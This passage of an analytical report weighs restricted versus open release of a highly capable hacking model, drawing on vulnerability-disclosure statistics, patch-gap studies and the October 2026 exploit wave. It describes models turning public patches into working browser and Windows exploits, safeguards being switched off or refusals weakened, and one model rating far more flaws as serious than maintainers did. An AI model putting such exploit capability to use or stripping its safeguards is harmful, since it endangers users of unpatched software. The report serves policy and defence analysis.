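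In the game, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, but this assumes attackers cannot get the new capability until the developer releases it. If attackers could find substitutes at a rate of 2 per year, they would have a 60% chance of finding one within those 24 weeks. The result also depends on an assumed penalty for delay and on the AI panel's estimates, so it is weak guidance for a real release.

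### Which policy wins most often

To compare the four policies, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of thirteen uncertain inputs, then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for each input. The table shows how often each policy had the highest score.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
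| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Controlled access won in only 7.7% of combinations with the narrowest ranges, and its share more than quadrupled with the widest. These percentages are the share of combinations in which a policy wins, so they depend on the ranges chosen and are not the probability that the policy is right.

The simulation is more useful for finding which inputs matter. The next table shows controlled access's share of wins when one input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its main range.

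| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Attackers' substitution rate | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-off losses from controlled access itself | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Faster substitution by attackers weakens the case for control, but the amount of opportunistic misuse matters about three times as much, and the benefits of wider access also matter more than substitution. In every run, the benefits of open weights are assumed to be at least as large as those of controlled access, which Commey calls the most consequential structural assumption.

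Safeguarded open weights do well partly because the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse in the main example, even though skilled users can remove them. This may be too optimistic, because once a skilled user shares a copy without safeguards, opportunistic attackers can download it. The policy would then work more like open weights with minimal restrictions, which are rarely the best option.

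In the main example, the defender window does slightly better than releasing open weights with safeguards, and its best length is 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the simulation's two-year maximum. The example assumes that attackers need over a year on average to find a substitute, but open-weight models have recently caught up on some hacking tasks in about four months.

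### Constant rates

A constant rate means that attackers who still lack a substitute are as likely to find one in the first week as in the twentieth. In practice the chance probably starts low and rises, because training a model to a given level gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They call this the access effect, because the falling cost lets more developers reach the same level.

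If attackers are unlikely to get a substitute model at first, the early months are safer for defenders than the formula implies. For example, if a substitute arrives after exactly six months, rather than six months on average, the fast defenders' chance of finishing first rises from 63% to 86%, and the slow defenders' chance rises from 26% to 39%.

However, the same assumption of a constant deployment rate overstates slow defenders' chances of finishing in time. It gives a company that takes twelve months on average some chance of finishing in the first few weeks. If the company's repairs always take close to twelve months, it has no chance of finishing within a six-month window.

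### A successor during the window

Commey and Landolt et al. each consider only one model. During 2026, though, stronger models arrived every few months, and any of them can end the defender window early if attackers can use it.

Suppose λ = 2 covers only substitutes at the old level, and attackers also get a stronger model every six months on average. The combined rate is then 4 per year. In a six-month window, the fast defenders' chance falls from 63% to 49%, and the slow defenders' from 26% to 18%.

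A successor that only defenders can use may help them find and repair flaws faster, but it does little if they are waiting for customers to install updates. It can also show that earlier work was incomplete, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox. Commey's formula treats protection as finished once defenders deploy it, but a stronger model gives them a new list of flaws to repair. Astra came out five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a company that needs a year to make its repairs would still have been working on the first list.

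Pilz and colleagues give a more hopeful account of successors. They describe a performance effect, in which falling costs also let the biggest spenders train better models for the same money and so stay ahead as older capabilities spread. Defenders with the newest model could then find flaws before attackers with older models exploit them. This advantage shrinks if the best models approach a ceiling and weaker ones catch up, and it helps only defenders who get the newest model and have the staff to act on its findings.

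### Using the time to adapt

Developers cannot rely on keeping a fixed capability scarce for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to build, and controlling a fixed level of ability, which soon becomes cheap. The ability to break into a power grid is an example of a fixed level of ability. Keeping it from everyone would require increasingly intrusive monitoring that became less effective over time.

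Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Much of this preparation needs no access to the withheld model. For example, governments can train the operators of essential services and plan for recovery after a major attack. The buffer can therefore help organisations that no developer has selected for access, if somebody warns them. This kind of preparation raises μ in the formula.

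Good forecasts can lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start preparing as soon as a dangerous ability is clearly on its way. AISI's steep trend was visible in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Toner also supports modest delays before capabilities become widely available, but concedes that very fast progress could make the buffer too short. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

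*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Lawfare adds that restricted access makes a developer's claims about its model harder to check. This makes adaptation harder, since defenders need to know which claims to prepare for.

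### The case for longer restriction

The strongest reason to restrict a model for longer is to keep its capabilities from opportunistic attackers. Many of them cannot steal a model, train one or get past strong safeguards, so restriction may deny them the capability until somebody publishes a comparable model. If a state agency finds a substitute in three months, that doesn't help these attackers unless the agency shares it.

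A developer that restricts a model can also release it later if the danger turns out to be small, but it cannot recall published parameters if the danger turns out to be large. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows the substitution rates or the likely misuse, even if release looks slightly better on average. Commey includes a one-off penalty for such losses, but chose its size for illustration.

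Both reasons weaken once a comparable open-weight model exists. After GLM-5.3 came out, opportunistic attackers could get a model that builds browser attacks even if Mythos Preview was withheld, although some would still lack the skill or hardware to run it. Open-weight models remained further behind at attacking whole networks, so withholding Mythos Preview could still deny these attackers some capability there.

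## What did the months of restricted access achieve?

Defenders used the months after April to find flaws, and they found far more than they could repair. The companies in Project Glasswing disclosed more than twice as many flaws as they would have without access, if Chinese technology firms are a fair comparison. Nobody has yet shown that these extra disclosures reduced attacks. By November, about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported in open-source software had a known repair, which protects only people who install it.

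### Found, reported and patched

The largest numbers are counts of flaws found. On 22 May, Anthropic said its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in one month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

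Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000 flaws. By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for up to 90 days so the software's owner can repair it, and most of these flaws were still private in May. Anthropic also didn't say who judged how severe the flaws were.

Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

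| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported privately to the maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The top row includes suspected flaws that nobody has checked. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws in that row and confirmed 6,009. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a confirmed flaw may still be a duplicate or one that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The November figures also include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

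The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled between May and November, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and the people who repair open-source software were already overloaded. By late August, the first reason no longer applied to the May reports. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws.

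Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that own their code can act faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic code-scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has since published more, but *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the records were inconsistent. In September, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

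Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's own counts of "serious" flaws are therefore probably much too high.

### What the public records show

Another way to measure Glasswing's results is to count the flaws that companies disclose publicly, usually with a repair and an entry in an international list. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more high-severity and critical flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May.

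The timing suggests that Mythos Preview contributed to the increase in disclosures, but Epoch AI cautions that higher spending may explain part of it. Glasswing came with large usage credits, and companies that search their code much harder will find more flaws with almost any good model. There is also no comparison group, so the increase includes the effect of whatever was raising disclosures everywhere.

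Mosk addresses the second problem by comparing 13 Glasswing companies, the twelve launch members and IBM, with 267 Chinese technology firms. Anthropic's terms had barred the Chinese firms from its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. The study covers the six months before and after the launch, and estimates:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect allows for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect allows for changes that affect all firms. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has joined and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than other firms' did.

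Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means an increase of about 120% (e^0.784 is 2.19). For the average Glasswing firm, that is about 36 extra flaws a month on top of 29. The increase was larger for flaws that could do the most damage. When Mosk tested a false launch date one year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the launch caused the increase.

Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40%. This estimate is less certain, with a 95% interval from a slight decrease to about a doubling. These firms are more like the Glasswing members, and they could use the best public American models. Some may have been among the unnamed organisations with access to Mythos Preview.

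However, part of the difference between 40% and 120% is probably due to timing, because the two estimates cover different periods. The comparison with non-Chinese firms stops in May, before Glasswing expanded. Even compared with Chinese firms, disclosures had risen by only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

The number of published flaws found by the Glasswing firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which is the best evidence that access helped. But these flaws account for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders, who had no access, roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. These people may have been using public AI models, but this can't be determined from the study.

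### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

A count of disclosed flaws cannot show how many remain, how many a company has found but not published, or whether users are safer, so Mosk also looked at attacks. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number they exploited did not change detectably, so the lower share doesn't by itself show that defenders succeeded. The total number of flaws grew, and attackers weren't using most of the extra ones. If attackers exploit two flaws out of 100 one year and two out of 200 the next, the share halves even though the number exploited stays the same.

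Some of them might have become useful to attackers later. Mosk notes that before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the attacks on unknown flaws seen between April and September, so any benefit would take time to appear. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks on these firms' products, though they do rule out a doubling.

Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs, at least for flaws that companies fixed and disclosed. But by these estimates, the 13 firms together made only about 470 extra disclosures a month, while Anthropic's partners said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The partners may have been struggling to repair flaws that do not yet appear in any public record.

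### The gap between a patch and its installation

After a programmer writes a repair, others have to test it, build it into a new version and release it, and then users have to install it. This delay, called the patch gap, is dangerous because the repair itself shows attackers where the flaw is. In open-source projects, the changed code is often public before the new version is ready.

Turning a patch into an attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, so keeping code private does not prevent such attacks. Anthropic's public models could also build some of these attacks when the company switched off their safeguards.

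In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a downloadable model could use public code changes to attack a browser. It gave GLM-5.3, which had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser attacks, a released version of the browser and the public code changes made since. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. An attacker could have used them to steal files from someone's computer just by getting that person to visit a prepared web page.

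Installing updates promptly would not have helped, because Mozilla had not yet shipped the fixes that the model was reading. Only the browser's maker can shorten the wait before a fix ships.

However, the six successes are not independent, because each also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered for every version. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The same approach failed on Chrome, even after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026) adds that the tests took place in a specially prepared environment, so they do not show that any user could repeat the attack.

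The experiment still makes unfinished patching look more worrying. Once a patch is public, an attacker with a good enough model can start from it instead of having to find the flaw without help, and such a model has been free to download since late August. A long period of restricted access could therefore leave some users worse off if it produced many patches that reached them slowly.

### October 2026

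Between 16 and 23 October, so many serious security problems became public that people in the field called the month "Black October". The table is based on *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron of what happened next.

| Problem | Date of fix | Known consequences by early November |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites | 21 October | Widespread attempts, and attackers took over 24 firewalls |
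| A flaw in Brotli, software that compresses web data | 21 October | Listed by the US government as exploited, with few details public |
| Four flaws in Plex, a program for streaming films at home | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| A flaw of maximum severity in GitLab, a platform for writing software | 21 October | None reported |
| An earlier GitLab flaw | 12 October | Attempted attacks, including on the Alpine Linux project |
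| Eight compromised keys at eMudhra, which certifies websites' identities | 17 October | No confirmed misuse |

The PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm because they could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that two groups of defenders found them with AI. The company Calif used OpenAI's models through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work.

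The defenders lost much of their head start when details leaked before PHP issued a fix. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official announcement, and doesn't know how the attacker got the details. After the announcement, Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026).

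Few of these attempts are known to have succeeded. An attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target, and Wiz saw no complete success in its data. The best-documented damage is the takeover of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. The security firm Dream Research discovered the attacks, and Palo Alto Networks' researchers confirmed the results. In November, the security company Check Point also reported attacks on organisations in several countries.

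Palo Alto Networks had access to Mythos Preview as a launch member of Glasswing, but this had not protected its customers from a flaw in PHP, which its firewalls use for their management pages. Six months after Glasswing began, defenders were still finding highest-severity flaws in software that most of the web depends on.

Patching PHP also shows why fixes arrive unevenly. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) told customers to update every server and rebuild every packaged copy of a program that contains PHP. Some packages had to wait for another project to update first. PHP made no new official release for versions 8.1 and older, although it published the repaired code for some of them and some Linux suppliers made their own updates. Sundararajan notes that volunteers did much of the work.

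Plex is a simpler case of the patch gap. Its fixes had been available since early August, but in October attackers were still breaking into machines whose owners had not installed them.

AI clearly helped to find the PHP flaws, but its role in the attacks is much less certain. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the firewall attackers' machines, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Hacktron tested whether models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target. The leading closed models did so within hours, while the open models Hacktron tried did not. An attacker with only an open model might therefore have been unable to adapt the attack, though Hacktron expects the gap between open and closed models to shrink.

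The events of October are evidence that AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and weaker evidence of a wave of AI-run attacks. On 29 October, hackers were also suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but thefts of this kind were common before AI models could hack, and no evidence yet links this one to AI.

### Defenders without access

Organisations outside the access programmes complain that they have to defend themselves with weaker tools while attackers look for substitutes. Hugging Face, for example, had to use the open-weight GLM-5.2 when it investigated the July attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack could help stop millions more, although a critic in the same article called this overstated.

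Mosk's results support part of the complaint. Disclosures by Chinese firms did not rise the way Glasswing members' did, so the Chinese firms' products probably kept more undiscovered flaws. Those flaws can also harm people outside China, because attackers take over routers and cameras in large numbers and use them together.

Independent researchers who search other companies' software for flaws in return for rewards may also have earned less after Glasswing's launch. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing members' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them after the launch, probably because the members' own teams found them first. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' products, so some of the benefit reached organisations without access.

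Many volunteer maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so more time would have helped them more than access to Mythos Preview. Defenders also had other ways to get a strong model. Calif, for example, found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's models, not Mythos Preview. The complaint is most convincing for organisations with the staff to fix what a better model finds.

### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

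In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's parameters had become public in April. GLM-5.3, which was about as capable, had been available to download for over a month, and he saw little sign of serious harm. He expected such a release to cause more security incidents, but thought it would speed up an existing problem rather than create a new kind of danger.

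He was answering strong warnings. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had written in its announcement that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. In May it added that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models.

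In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after Black October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe. He stressed that he is not a security expert.

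Events since August support Lambert against the most alarming predictions. GLM-5.3 has been free to download for months, and Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers could weaken its refusals while keeping most of its other abilities. Essential services have not collapsed. GPT-5.5's public release in the spring did not cause a disaster either, although that model had safeguards and was worse at building browser attacks.

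But GLM-5.3 is an imperfect stand-in for an open release of Mythos in April. It was further behind Mythos at attacking whole networks. It also arrived after defenders had spent almost five months on repairs, including the 271 in Firefox. At Mosk's average rate, the 13 Glasswing firms would have disclosed roughly 2,000 extra flaws by then. Criminals with the same ability in April could have attacked software that still contained most of those flaws.

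Lambert's first judgement also came early. GLM-5.3 had been available for only nine weeks when he wrote his second post, and outsiders often notice late that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Among the exploited flaws in ordinary software companies' products in Mosk's data, about a third had no public evidence of an attack until more than 90 days after publication.

Laboratory results, such as the Firefox attacks, support the warnings of severe harm. These results show what a model can do for a skilled attacker, but not how many attackers will use it or how much damage they will cause. Lambert points out that the Firefox attacker would still have had to get people to visit the prepared page. The warnings are also hard to test, because neither Wiblin nor Anthropic said how much damage would count as a disaster or as severe. Epoch AI was more specific in June. It expected that wide availability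 would require much faster patching to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

A quiet period after a delay cannot settle whether the delay was needed, because both sides would expect one. Suppose that someone is undecided between two accounts. In one, an open Mythos in April would have done great harm and the delay prevented most of it. In the other, there was never much danger. If the chance of a quiet autumn is 70% in the first account and 90% in the second, seeing one should raise this person's belief in the second account only from 50% to 56%:

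0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56

A quiet summer after an open release in April would have been much stronger evidence for the second account. If such a summer had only a 10% chance under the first account, belief in the second would rise to 90%. These probabilities are invented, but an open release would provide the stronger test whenever the delay itself makes calm more likely.

For the same reason, Anthropic cannot claim the lack of a disaster as proof that Glasswing worked. Better evidence would be a fall in attacks on unknown flaws in members' products, compared with similar products from firms without access. Mosk had found no fall in such attacks by autumn, but there were only about four a month across all the Glasswing firms, so even a large fall would have been hard to detect in six months.
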